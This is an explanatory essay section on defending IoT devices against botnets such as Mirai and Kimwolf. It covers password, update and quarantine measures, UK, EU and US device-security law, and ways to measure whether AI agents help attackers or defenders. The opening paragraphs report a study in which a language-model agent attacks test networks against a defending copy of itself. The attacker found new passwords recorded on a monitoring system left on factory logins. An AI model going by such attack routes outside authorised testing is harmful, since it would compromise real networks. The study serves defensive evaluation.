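Language-model agents may become practical defenders sooner because they can use existing administration tools. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6 against itself on realistic test networks. The defender had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. On a network modelled on two critical organisations, the attacker captured all 15 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to six and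 tripled the time the attack took.

The attacker still won on the company network. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new ones. A smaller model did worse in the same role, locking itself out after four hours, and the attacker captured 11 machines, as many as with no defender. These were single runs, but they suggest that a defence agent can fail because of default passwords, the weakness that made Mirai possible.

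### What slows a botnet

Simpler measures may protect IoT devices more than a better defence agent would. The table sorts these measures by the part of a botnet's growth they affect.

| Measure | What it reduces | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for IoT devices | Devices an intruder can reach | Plausible, but no measured effect on botnets here |
| Unique passwords | Devices with a usable weakness | No shared factory passwords in six best-selling devices, but no measured effect on infections |
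| Automatic updates | Devices with a usable weakness | Mirai shrank after Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers, though other causes may have contributed |
| Quarantine by the internet provider | Time a device stays infected | 92% of infections gone within 14 days |

Separate networks limit what an intruder can do after the first break-in. If a hotel group kept 200 devices on one network, an intruder who took over a thermostat could use it to attack the other 199, but only 19 if the group split the devices evenly across ten networks. Separation would do little against a flaw that attackers can reach directly from the internet, and few households would set up several networks.

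A unique password defeats a list like Mirai's only if it is hard to predict. One based on the device's serial number may be easy to work out. Eight random letters and digits allow about 200 trillion combinations, compared with the 62 logins on Mirai's list. Automatic updates also fix software flaws, without relying on the owner's attention, but only for as long as the manufacturer keeps issuing them.

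The 92% figure for quarantine comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study of 220 internet provider customers who had Mirai infections. The provider quarantined some customers by restricting their connections until they had dealt with the problem. Emails alone had no observable effect. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without the provider notifying the customer, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%.

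If infections end at a constant rate and both figures cover 14 days, the clean-up that quarantine adds would by itself take about eight to 12 days on average. In the growth model, clean-up at about that speed substantially reduced infections from a slow worm but hardly affected one that spread like Mirai, so quarantine would do little against the scripts criminals already use. Providers could do better by isolating suspicious devices automatically, though they would sometimes disconnect a working alarm or medical monitor by mistake.

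### What the law requires

Britain has regulated consumer IoT devices under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act since 29 April 2024. The Act has three main security requirements. Passwords must be chosen by the user or unique to each device, and manufacturers may not base the unique ones on simple counters or public information. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting flaws. They must also tell buyers how long the device will receive security updates, but the law sets no minimum period.

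The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, they will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and, where appropriate, with automatic security updates switched on. They will also have to handle flaws for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

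The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the main security duties generally don't apply to products sold before the 2027 date unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. If devices last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, half of those in use at the end of 2032 will predate the main rules. The rules will also be hard to enforce against sellers of cheap TV boxes who change brand names or ship from abroad.

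The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices. A 2020 law sets security standards for IoT devices that federal agencies buy. The Federal Communications Commission has created a security label, but both the label and NIST's guidance for manufacturers are voluntary. California has required reasonable security features since 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. Manufacturers rarely want to make a separate version for one state, so this rule may also protect buyers elsewhere.

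Not all of these laws would have stopped Kimwolf. Many of the TV boxes it infected had a diagnostic feature that needed no password, which a rule about password quality doesn't clearly cover. The EU's requirement for secure default settings fits this case better. None of the three approaches gives owners a way to repair a camera that its maker no longer supports.

### Data that would show who gains more

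To tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from agents, researchers should follow the same device models over several years and record when a defender found each flaw, when an update was released, when half of the devices had installed it, and when attackers first used the flaw. Counting the flaws that agents find is not enough, because both sides can use the same flaw. If agents caused the first attack to come 20 days earlier but half of the devices to be updated only five days earlier, defenders would be worse off even if they found more flaws than before.

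The researchers would also need to count exposed devices. A flaw left open for a week in a popular router can do more harm than one left open for years in a rare thermostat. They could add up the days each reachable device stays vulnerable, then check whether the total rises or falls as agents become common. Sales figures alone would not be enough, because many vulnerable devices are behind routers or unused.

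A randomised trial could show whether agent testing helps. Internet providers could offer it to some households, with their consent, and give others the usual advice. If 0.15% of households have an infected device, as in Sasaki and colleagues' sample, the trial would need about 31,000 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving. If the outcome were vulnerable devices, found in 0.36% of households, about 13,000 per group would be enough. Organisations with many devices could run a similar trial across their sites and would get results sooner because they can check every device themselves.
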